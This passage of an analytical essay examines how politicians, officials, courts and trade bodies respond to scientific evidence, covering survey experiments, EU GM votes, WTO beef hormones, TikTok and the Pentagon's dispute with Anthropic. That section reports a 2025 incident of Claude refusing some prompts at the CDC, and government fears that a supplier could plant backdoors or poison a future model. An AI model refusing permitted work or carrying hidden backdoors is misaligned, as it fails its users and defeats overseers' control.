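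Dahlmann and Petersen, in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, expect unambiguous evidence to change politicians' minds eventually, because few could deny it for years and keep the credibility they need to get elected. That is plausible, but a survey that takes minutes can't test a prediction about what happens over years.

### Having to give reasons

People who must defend a judgement often think about it harder and more even-handedly, so reformers have suggested making politicians explain how they interpret evidence. Christensen and Moynihan (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested this with 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 citizens. The respondents compared two suppliers of elder care, one with 83% of its clients satisfied and the other with 75%. Some also had to write an argument for their answer that they could use in a discussion with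 someone who thought the other supplier was better.

| Estimated share answering correctly | Result most contradicts their views | Result most supports their views |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no reasons required | 57% | 92% |
| Politicians, reasons required | 44% | 98% |
| Citizens, no reasons required | 32% | 83% |
| Citizens, reasons required | 47% | 81% |

Having to give reasons narrowed the citizens' gap from 51 points to 34, a marginally significant change, but widened the politicians' gap from 35 points to 54. Lack of effort does not explain the politicians' wider gap. In a separate experiment on school performance, councillors who had to write a justification spent 29 seconds looking at the figures, compared with 24 for the rest.

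The effect came from councillors in office for at least five years. Newly elected ones showed no change. The experienced councillors tended to cite the figures when they liked them, and more often turned to other considerations, such as fairness or staff training, when they didn't. Christensen and Moynihan suspect that politicians learn on the job to treat a request for reasons as a request to defend their side, but they did not design the experiment to test that idea. Both Danish studies surveyed the same 2,445 councillors in late 2014, so neither is an independent check on the other.

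These error rates give a rough estimate of how much a partisan official weakens evidence by passing it on. In the earlier example, a good test from a trusted sender had a likelihood ratio of 20, and a government that gained 6 politically from the ban needed a ratio of 6 to lift it. Suppose the minister hears the result only from an official who opposes the product, and who reads unwelcome results correctly 57% of the time and welcome ones 92% of the time. That official will report a pass for 57% of safe products and about 10% of dangerous ones. The ratio falls to about 5.5, which is below 6, so the government keeps the ban.

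An official who wants the product would report a pass for 92% of safe products and 45% of dangerous ones, so this official is only about twice as likely to pass a safe product as a dangerous one. A pass from an official who opposes the product is more persuasive, as Calvert's argument about biased advisers predicts, but less frequent. Real losses are probably smaller, since a pass or a fail is easier to interpret than a table of client numbers.

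### Civil servants and aid officials

Ministers seldom read statistical tables themselves, so how their staff read them may matter more. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 employees of the World Bank and Britain's then aid ministry, the Department for International Development, both of which require their staff to be impartial. Some respondents read figures from a trial of a skin cream. The others read the same figures presented as a study of whether raising the minimum wage had increased the incomes of the poor. The figures were chosen to mislead anyone who compared only two of the four numbers. Of those who read the skin cream version, 65% answered correctly, compared with 45% of those who read the minimum wage version, which is worse than guessing.

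Ideology explains only part of that 20-point drop. The staff rated their own views on income inequality from 1 to 10. Each step towards accepting inequality made them about 1.4 points more likely to read the figures correctly when the minimum wage had hurt the poor, and about 1.6 points less likely when it had helped them. Across the whole scale, the difference is 13 or 14 points, well below the 35 points between Danish politicians at the two extremes. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that career staff are less swayed by ideology than elected politicians when they read evidence. The minimum wage question was also longer and described a messier kind of study, which may have caused errors unrelated to ideology. Staff with economics degrees did better on both versions.

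Wording affected choices even when nobody had an ideological stake. Banuri and colleagues asked the same staff to choose between a safe and a risky treatment in an epidemic. When the options described how many people would be saved, 22% chose the risky treatment, compared with 65% when equivalent options described how many would die. Officials could therefore respond differently to a test report that gives a failure rate than to one that gives the matching pass rate.

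Discussion may help with some of these errors. In a follow-up, 81 of the ministry's economists answered alone in the morning of a staff retreat, and 78 of them answered again in pairs that afternoon. Accuracy on the table rose by 12%, but the effect of wording did not shrink. According to a World Bank brief, discussion also removed the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue something because one has already spent money on it. But the economists had already answered the same questions that morning, so the experiment could not separate the effect of discussion from that of practice.

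*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) measured how far people's beliefs move when they have read the evidence correctly, which the work above does not show. It tested 400 people, most of them at workshops or headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers. Each participant assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme, saw new results and then assigned them again. For example, someone who expected enrolment to rise by 2 points, saw a study showing 4 and moved to 3 had given the study a weight of one half.

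Respondents gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected. The odds of giving a result more than half the weight were about twice as high for good news as for bad. They also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise a result is. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six typical studies, a person with both biases would expect a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for a perfect Bayesian, and would be too sure of that estimate. Someone averaging old beliefs with new results should give the results a weight between 0 and 1, but only 55% of the measured weights fell in that range. The preference for good news was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only those weights. The data did not show that policymakers were more biased than researchers, though policymakers started out more confident and less familiar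 with the programmes.

Officials who overlook the margin of error give a careful study little more credit than a careless one, so companies and others who submit evidence gain little from better tests. Changing how precision is presented can help. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more sensibly to sample sizes than to the equivalent confidence intervals. When a government is deciding on a foreign product, officials may also disagree about whether a result is good news, since a passed test may please the trade ministry and embarrass the minister who announced the ban.

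### When research changed policy

The most encouraging results come from Brazil, where Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with the national association of municipalities for *How Research Affects Policy*. In one experiment, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, estimated the effect of preschool programmes on test scores and could then give up lottery tickets to see a study's result. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and those who saw a result moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it. They gave larger studies more weight. About a quarter did not change their estimates, but the researchers found no sign that officials on average favoured results that confirmed their expectations.

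All the studies came from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. The Brazilian officials gave the American studies as much weight as the others, although Brazil is closer in income to Jamaica and Colombia. The studies' foreign origin alone didn't stop the officials from learning from them, but Brazil had no dispute over preschools with any of the three countries.

The other experiment, by Hjort and colleagues, measured policy. In late 2016 they randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which had raised tax payments in several trials. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. About 32% of municipalities in the comparison group used reminders, and attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points.

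That estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. It also applies only to the 38% of invited mayors who attended, so the invitation itself raised adoption by about 4 points. Mayors may just have learned that the letters existed, and a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. Hjort and colleagues also chose a policy that was cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial.

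American cities often did not use evidence that they had helped to produce. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began in the British government. The trials tested the wording of letters, emails and similar messages, for instance to get more people to pay overdue fines. In 21 trials the city reworded a message that it already sent, and in the other 52 it sent a new one. City staff helped design each trial and cleared the new wording with lawyers and managers beforehand. The cities went on to use the tested wording in 27% of cases.

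The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of those that had made no difference or made things worse. Adoption depended much more on whether the city had been sending the letter before the trial. Cities adopted the new wording 67% of the time if they had, and 12% of the time if the trial had created the letter. Forecasters, most of them academics, had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, not 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia, since rewording a letter that goes out every month takes little effort, while a new one needs someone to keep sending it. Asked what would help cities adopt more of the successful changes, staff ranked attention from senior decision makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

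These trials came close to ideal joint measurement, because the cities chose the question, helped write the test and ran it on their own residents. They had little reason to distrust the results, but most still didn't use them. If customs officers show the same inertia, they will tend to keep doing what they already do, so a long-standing ban would be harder to change than a new one.

### Why the two groups of results seem to clash

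Commitment explains a good part of the difference. A Danish councillor who has campaigned for public schools has a position to defend when a table favours a private one, while few Brazilian mayors have campaigned on reminder letters. The best support comes from single experiments in which researchers kept the numbers the same and changed only the subject. Accuracy fell when they relabelled "school A" as a private school, and when they presented numbers about a skin cream as numbers about a minimum wage. Comparing Denmark with Brazil is weaker evidence, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

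Danish politicians also misread figures on road maintenance, an issue few people feel strongly about, so even a weak commitment can distort how someone reads evidence. The American cities had no ideological objection to better letters but mostly ignored them, so an official without strong commitments may be open to evidence and still do nothing with it.

The two studies also tested for different biases, so their findings are compatible. Hjort and colleagues found no bias when they checked whether officials resisted results that contradicted their forecasts. A mayor can be wrong about the effect of preschool on test scores without feeling that his politics have been attacked. The Danish researchers found a large bias, but they measured preferences about how society should work, which are closer to a person's identity.

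Evidence can also change everyone's estimates and leave them almost as far apart. Suppose one minister puts the probability that a product is dangerous at 0.8 and another puts it at 0.2. If a passed test halves the odds for both, their estimates fall to 0.67 and 0.11. Both have responded as Bayes's rule requires, but they still disagree, and both would still vote for a ban if their threshold were 0.1. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* cites several experiments in which partisan citizens moved towards facts that contradicted their opinions. As its title indicates, they moved less in hostile contexts.

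### A gesture from an adversary

When evidence comes from a rival state, hostility is normal. In Kydd's model of costly signals, a rival can overcome distrust with a risky gesture, such as admitting foreign inspectors. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) object in *The Price of Peace* that this treats how costly a gesture is as a property of the gesture alone, when it also depends on the observer. They ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people whose views changed most had needed the least reassurance, so the same signal widened the gap between hawks and doves.

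In the earlier inspection example, the offer raised the ratio of a passed test from 4.2 to nearly 13 because the government thought only 10% of fakers would make such an offer. A hawk may believe that 70% of fakers would make it and stage-manage the visit, in which case the ratio rises only to about 4.5. The government and the hawk agree about what happened but disagree about what a dishonest state would have done in the same position, which they cannot learn from the inspection.

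This also helps to explain why laboratory tests of costly signals, such as the one by Yoder and Haynes, support the theory more strongly. Their players met a stranger, while Americans who thought about Iran in 2015 had decades of opinions to draw on. Kertzer and colleagues studied citizens, not officials. Elites and ordinary people often respond alike in survey experiments, but the Danish politicians who became more biased when they had to give reasons are an exception.

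### From a questionnaire to a cabinet

Most of the officials in these experiments had little reason to resist the evidence, because the councillors' careers did not depend on which school had happier parents and the Brazilian mayors faced no threats from allies over tax letters. In terms of the decision rule, the experiments show how officials estimate the probability of danger but provide almost no evidence about the political gain from a ban. The reading errors measured in Denmark therefore add to the political obstacle and don't measure its size.

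Cabinets also have resources that the respondents lacked. The Danish councillors answered alone, could not reply "don't know" and had no statistician to ask. A health or telecommunications ministry employs people who would not misread a percentage. It is more likely to err in choosing which studies to commission and which to include in the summary, and none of these surveys tested that. Discussion in pairs helped the British economists with a question that had a right answer. The question of how much risk to accept has no right answer, and the cabinet members debating it depend on one another politically.

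Selection probably makes officials look more open to evidence than they are. Vivalt and Coville's respondents were mostly people who attend workshops on evaluating policy, and the Brazilian estimate describes mayors who chose to attend a talk about research. The evidence was also unusually easy to accept. The Danish tables were designed to be unambiguous, and a trusted national association hosted the talks in Brazil. An exporter's dossier usually goes to a government that doubts the exporter, and only the Iran experiment dealt with that kind of distrust.

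A dispute that lasts for years may give ministers more chances to absorb the evidence, as Dahlmann and Petersen hope, but it may also leave them with years of public statements to defend. Councillors who misread the table also faced no challenge, whereas a government that bans a foreign product may have to defend its reading of the evidence to its own legislature, a court or a trade panel that can reject it.

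## Votes, trade disputes and court cases in which governments had to answer the science

The European Union's member states vote several times a year on whether to let in a genetically modified (GM) crop, but the votes seldom produce a decision. When a company applies to sell GM food or animal feed in the EU, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, assesses the crop. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts a decision, and officials from the member states vote on it. Approving or rejecting the draft takes a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population between them. If neither side has one, the states vote again in an appeal committee. If that vote also produces no qualified majority, the Commission decides.

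According to the European Parliament, the seed company Bayer applied in April 2024 to renew the authorisation of the maize NK603 × T25, and EFSA issued a favourable opinion in November 2025. The member states deadlocked on 27 April 2026 and again on 2 June (European Parliament, 2026), and by early July the Commission had renewed the authorisation. The European Commission (2026) described another pair of deadlocks in October and November 2025, and in a separate reply to the Parliament (2026) it listed two more, in December and January. EU Reporter's *Commission authorizes ten genetically modified crops* describes ten crops that reached the market this way at once. The Commission complained in 2015 that the law's drafters had meant decisions to return to it only in exceptional cases, but that this had become the norm.

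### Why the votes did not matter

If states with 45% of the population support a crop, states with 35% oppose it and the rest abstain, the Commission authorises it. If a new study won over every abstaining state, support would reach 65% and the Commission would still authorise the crop. If the law treated a deadlock as a refusal, the original vote would keep the crop out. The outcome therefore depends on the default rule, which fixes what happens when decision makers cannot agree. Under the current rule, a company with a favourable EFSA opinion can win authorisation without majority support, as long as its opponents fall short of 65%.

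The default also lets ministers please voters at home by voting against a crop, knowing that the animal feed will arrive anyway. The votes are therefore poor evidence of what these governments would do if the decision were theirs alone, and they don't prove that EFSA's opinions persuaded nobody.

EFSA's opinions have their effect before the vote, when the Commission drafts its decision. If the draft departs from an EFSA opinion, the law requires the Commission to explain the difference. The Commission has little reason to invite that argument, so a favourable opinion normally leads to a favourable draft, which is then adopted by default.

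The Commission says it has a legal duty to authorise crops after a deadlock, but its conduct suggests it has more freedom. In March 2017 member states deadlocked over growing three GM maize varieties in Europe and over importing others, according to *GMOs fail to secure support of Member States* (2017), a release by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament. The Commission went on authorising imports but left the applications to grow GM maize undecided for years, although EFSA's advice was broadly favourable in both cases. It probably treated them differently because European livestock farmers depend on imported soya, much of it GM, whereas few European farmers were demanding GM maize seed.

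By then the EU had also given governments a way to refuse GM crops without disputing EFSA's scientific advice. A directive of March 2015 lets a member state ban the growing of a GM crop on its territory after the EU has authorised it. The state may cite town planning, land use, farm policy, socio-economic effects or public policy, but its grounds may not conflict with the environmental risk assessment. Seventeen countries soon used the directive to opt out across their whole territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom opted out for some regions. Monsanto, which owned the only GM maize then growing commercially in the EU, did not contest the opt-outs.

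This is close to what Sarewitz recommended, a debate that is openly about values instead of being presented as one about toxicity. New safety data can't reverse an opt-out, because the state never relied on safety to justify it. In April 2015 the Commission proposed extending opt-outs to imported food and feed. The European Parliament rejected the proposal by a large majority, partly because goods move freely within the EU and a national ban would be hard to enforce without border checks.

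The European Parliament has repeatedly argued that the Commission should not authorise GM crops when member states have not reached a qualified majority, and calls the practice a "democratic deficit". Its resolutions don't bind the Commission.

In April 2026, after almost three years without a formal position, EU governments reached a qualified majority for looser rules on plants made with newer genetic techniques, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026). Continued deadlock would have left the strict rules in place, so the governments that wanted change had to win over others.

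### Beef hormones and the WTO

The EU has kept another food ban for decades after losing the legal argument about the science. In the 1980s it banned the use of growth hormones in cattle, and from 1989 it applied the ban to imported beef. The United States and Canada, where farmers commonly use these hormones, regarded the ban as protectionism and challenged it at the WTO in 1996.

In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU had banned meat from hormone-treated cattle without basing the ban on a proper risk assessment. WTO rules require an assessment for such a ban, but they let a government choose how much risk to accept, even none. The studies that the EU relied on showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but didn't examine hormone residues in the meat. One expert, George Lucier, had estimated that such meat might cause one case of breast cancer among every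 million women. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because he had not derived it from studies of those residues.

The Appellate Body didn't find that the beef was safe. It overturned an earlier finding that the ban was disguised discrimination against imports, and it accepted that a government may sometimes rely on respected scientists who hold a minority view. The EU could therefore comply with the ruling either by lifting the ban or by producing a proper risk assessment.

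The EU chose to assess the risks of hormone-treated beef and commissioned 17 studies, but missed its deadline of May 1999. WTO arbitrators then allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year, and it put 100% duties on goods such as Roquefort cheese and truffles. In 2003 a new EU directive permanently banned one hormone, oestradiol, because the EU's scientific committee considered it a carcinogen. The directive provisionally banned the other five on the ground that the evidence was too incomplete for a full assessment, which can be a valid reason under WTO rules. The Appellate Body considered the dispute again in 2008 but could not decide whether the new ban complied. It found that the lower panel had compromised its impartiality by consulting two scientists who had worked on the international assessments in dispute.

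A trade deal eased the quarrel in May 2009. The EU opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from untreated cattle, starting at 20,000 tonnes a year, and the United States began to withdraw its tariffs. The quota later rose to 45,000 tonnes. In 2019, after the United States complained that other exporters were filling it, the EU agreed to reserve 35,000 tonnes for American beef within seven years. The EU never lifted the ban, and the deal did not require either side to change its view of the danger.

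The WTO ruling forced the EU to name the hormone it feared most and to present its case on the others as provisional. It also led to retaliatory tariffs on EU exports. But a WTO panel cannot order customs officers to release a shipment, and the EU decided that keeping the ban was worth the tariffs.

### A judge overturns a drug decision

A national court can order a government to admit a product, as an American judge did in *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013). The case concerned Plan B, a pill that prevents pregnancy if taken soon after sex. In December 2003, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 23 to 4 for sale without a prescription. Senior officials refused, and the FDA later allowed such sales only to buyers above a certain age.

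In December 2011 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, concluded that the newer one-pill version of the emergency contraceptive Plan B was safe and effective without a prescription at any age. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary in the Obama administration, overruled her, the first time a health secretary had publicly done so on a drug approval. Sebelius argued that the manufacturer had not supplied enough data on the youngest girls who might buy the pill.

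In April 2013 the federal judge Edward Korman called Sebelius's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". The precedent was that the FDA did not normally demand separate data on the youngest possible buyers of a non-prescription drug. Korman ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions within 30 days. The government appealed, but dropped the appeal that June and approved the one-pill version for all ages.

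Korman did not have to judge the pharmacology himself, because the government's own scientists had done so and he could compare their conclusion with their minister's reason for ignoring it. The case is a strong example of scientific evidence overturning a political decision, but a poor guide to what foreign exporters can expect, since few of them have the importing country's regulator on their side. The process was also slow, as campaigners had first petitioned the FDA in 2001.

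### Who puts evidence on the record

Judges in such cases usually look at the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it decided, so evidence has to be in the record by then. An American agency that wants to make a rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, and consider them before it issues the final version. Foreign companies and governments can also submit comments.

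In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They discarded very short comments, mass mailings and duplicates, then used a language model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664 comments. Against a hand-labelled sample, the extraction scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a measure that combines missed and false citations, where 1 is perfect.

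Companies included fewer citations than most other commenters. Among comments of equal length, those from universities had about 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and those from civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations had between 1.7 and 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations made up some of the difference by citing laws and government documents, which suggests that firms leave the formal argument to their associations.

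Tran and colleagues conclude that industry does not appear to overwhelm regulators with technical information through public comments alone. This goes slightly further than their method supports. They counted citations, which misses unpublished test results that a company describes in its own comments. They also removed reports appended to comments, where a firm might put its data. The study shows that companies rarely point regulators to evidence that someone else has checked, but it can't show how much private information they supply.

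Much of the evidence was new or was the commenter's own work, so a regulator who wanted independent confirmation would have to look for it. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 42% were to preprints, papers that no journal or conference had yet accepted. More than half of the organisations in the self-citation analysis cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Among businesses' self-citations, 64% were to preprints.

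Putting evidence on the record doesn't guarantee that it will change the rule. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will survive in court. This is what Boswell calls the legitimising use of expertise, here aimed at judges. Still, when an agency answers an objection in writing, it gives the objector a response to challenge.

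### TikTok's proposed safeguards

American courts judge the government's evidence more leniently when it invokes national security. TikTok, a video app then wholly owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, spent years negotiating safeguards with American officials. Under its proposal of August 2022, which was about 90 pages long, the American company Oracle would store Americans' data and inspect the app's source code. A separate subsidiary, with a board that the government could vet, would control access to the data, and officials could shut the app down.

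TikTok's plan offered officials something close to joint measurement, but they concluded it was not enough. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok by 19 January 2025 or see it banned. TikTok sued, arguing that the plan's safeguards would deal with the risk without restricting speech.

In December 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. ByteDance had proposed safeguards instead of a sale, but officials told the judges that they could not verify compliance, because the source code ran to some two billion lines and Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years. They also did not trust ByteDance to keep its word. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The judges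 did not test the safeguards themselves, but accepted that officials who had negotiated over them for years could reasonably find them inadequate.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law in January 2025. It relied on the danger that China could obtain data on the app's 170 million American users, and gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about that danger. It declined to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers were not allowed to see, a choice Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed.

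Deference may well have led to the right answer here. Chinese law can oblige a company to help the state, so officials had grounds for doubting ByteDance whatever its managers intended. If they thought ByteDance was as likely as not to hide a problem, the earlier formula gives even a perfect inspection a likelihood ratio of only 2. But under the courts' approach, almost no finding TikTok could have produced would have won it the case.

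Later decisions about TikTok followed politics more closely than any technical review. President Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, repeatedly postponed enforcement while negotiating a sale. In January 2026 a joint venture led by American and allied investors took over the American business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, is a better test of how much evidence can influence a decision, because the government made a specific technical claim and the company answered it. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare,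 which it said Claude could not yet carry out reliably.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. The formal determinations, dated 3 March, relied on two different laws, and courts would judge the determinations separately.

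#### Could the company alter a deployed model?

The official justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. It argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors. If true, this would be a serious danger.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the evidence. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. A delivered model does not change by itself, and to update it the company has to train a new model and replace the old one entirely. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in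 operations. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests, and it cannot see what the Pentagon's staff type into the model.

The government changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of Claude.

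The technical evidence disproved a technical claim within weeks, but the designation stayed in place. The new claim was much harder to disprove, because no test can show that a company will never sabotage a model it has yet to build. The Pentagon's own testing offered some protection, and the record contained no explanation of why officials thought it inadequate. They could reasonably have argued that tests miss well-hidden flaws, but that would apply to every supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The remaining reason for the designation was that officials did not trust the company.

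#### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August 2026, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and that the government's security rationale appeared to be a pretext. Michael had written his memorandum one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. Before that, the government's files contained no record of concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The day after the determination, Michael emailed the company about the contract to say that "we are very close here". Lin barred the agencies that had acted on the orders from enforcing them, but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else.

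The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of the law simply by training it to refuse certain tasks. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the two judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered its motives irrelevant. They also had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, since that court had applied a different law.

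| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | sabotage, or otherwise "subvert" a system | sabotage, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did skipped procedures matter? | Yes | No, they were harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

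The wording of the two laws determined how much the technical evidence counted. A judge who must find a risk of covert sabotage will want to know what the company can do to a model after delivery, but this hardly matters if openly training the model to refuse is enough to meet the law's test. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage".

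Claude does refuse some requests, and a commander has good reason to want to know in advance which ones. The government's briefs repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon's own tests can also find trained refusals before it accepts a model, so the evidence on testing remained relevant to whether the department needed such a severe measure. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

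Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" in the law and so covers only subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces contract terms it dislikes. National Law Review adds that software companies could qualify merely because they can push updates or cut off customers who don't pay. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government's position, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. That is a strong argument for changing supplier, but a weaker one for a designation that also stops other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

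The courts also disagreed about whether evidence could have changed Hegseth's mind. The law normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond before a designation. According to the company's petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority considered the missing steps harmless because they "would not have affected" the decision. Lin wrote of the parallel designation that Hegseth's commitment to his course did not rule out the possibility that fuller information would have changed his mind. The majority's approach makes it easier to excuse officials from hearing the other side when they have plainly made up their minds.

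On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, while the request was pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The litigation is separate from the export controls that the government briefly placed on two Anthropic models in June.

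### When a duty to give reasons makes evidence count

A government that must justify a ban keeps its political motives, but it may have to pay more to act on them. The decision rule can include this. Suppose a court will overturn a ban with probability r. The product then comes in anyway, and the government also bears a cost c, such as a public defeat. Allowing the product is now the better choice if

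V − pH ≥ B − rc/(1 − r).

With V = 10 and H = 100 as before, a product that tests have shown to be only 1% likely to be dangerous gives a left side of 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 9. If the political gain B is 12 and there is no court, the government bans the product. If it has a 50% chance of losing in court, at an expected cost of 4, the right side falls from 12 to 8 and it allows the product. The evidence raises r by making a ban harder to defend, and leaves B unchanged.

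If a government loses nothing by losing in court, c is zero and r drops out of the formula, so the government may as well try the ban and let a judge stop it. That would explain why officials sometimes defend decisions in court when their own lawyers must expect to lose. The exporter can still win on the evidence, but only after paying for the lawsuit and waiting for the result.

Judicial deference lowers r. If judges accept the government's account of a security risk nine times in ten, the right side rises to about 11.6 and the government keeps the ban, even with the same test results. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Anthropic designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation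 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Any company that challenges a security decision in wartime will face a similar comparison.

Judges have good reasons to defer. They have no intelligence service and little technical staff, and a mistaken order could lead to deaths. But a security decision combines a judgement about how much risk to accept with claims about facts, and elected governments have much more right to decide the acceptable risk than to decide the facts. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks, which is a judgement about acceptable risk. Whether a company can switch off a delivered model is a factual question that engineers can answer. The California case shows that a judge can defer to officials on how much risk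 is acceptable and still examine such a claim closely. In the TikTok case, the courts also deferred on a factual prediction about whether the safeguards would work.

For evidence to constrain a decision, the law must also make that decision depend on a fact. Korman could hold Sebelius to the FDA's usual standards for safety and effectiveness, and the WTO could ask the EU for a risk assessment. A European government that bans GM maize on planning grounds also gives reasons, but toxicological evidence cannot refute them. Where the law accepts such reasons, a duty to explain produces more honest explanations but does not overturn the ban.

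Foreign parties that submit evidence benefit less than domestic ones from governments' duties to answer it. A foreign government usually can't sue over an import ban in the other country's courts, so after China banned Japanese seafood, Japan had to rely on diplomacy and the WTO. Foreign companies can sometimes sue, with mixed results. In 2026, Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, persuaded the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had made procedural errors in designating it. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted, the judges refused to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference, but they sent the designation back without cancelling it. Hesai can presumably now submit its evidence to the Pentagon.

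## Huawei and Britain's 5G network

In January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei to supply part of its 5G network, and in July it ordered the removal of the company's equipment. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the branch of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber security, published its technical reasoning both times, so outsiders can see what changed between the two decisions. The NCSC knew Huawei's equipment unusually well because British officials had spent years directing a laboratory set up to find faults in it.

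### A laboratory that Huawei owned and Britain directed

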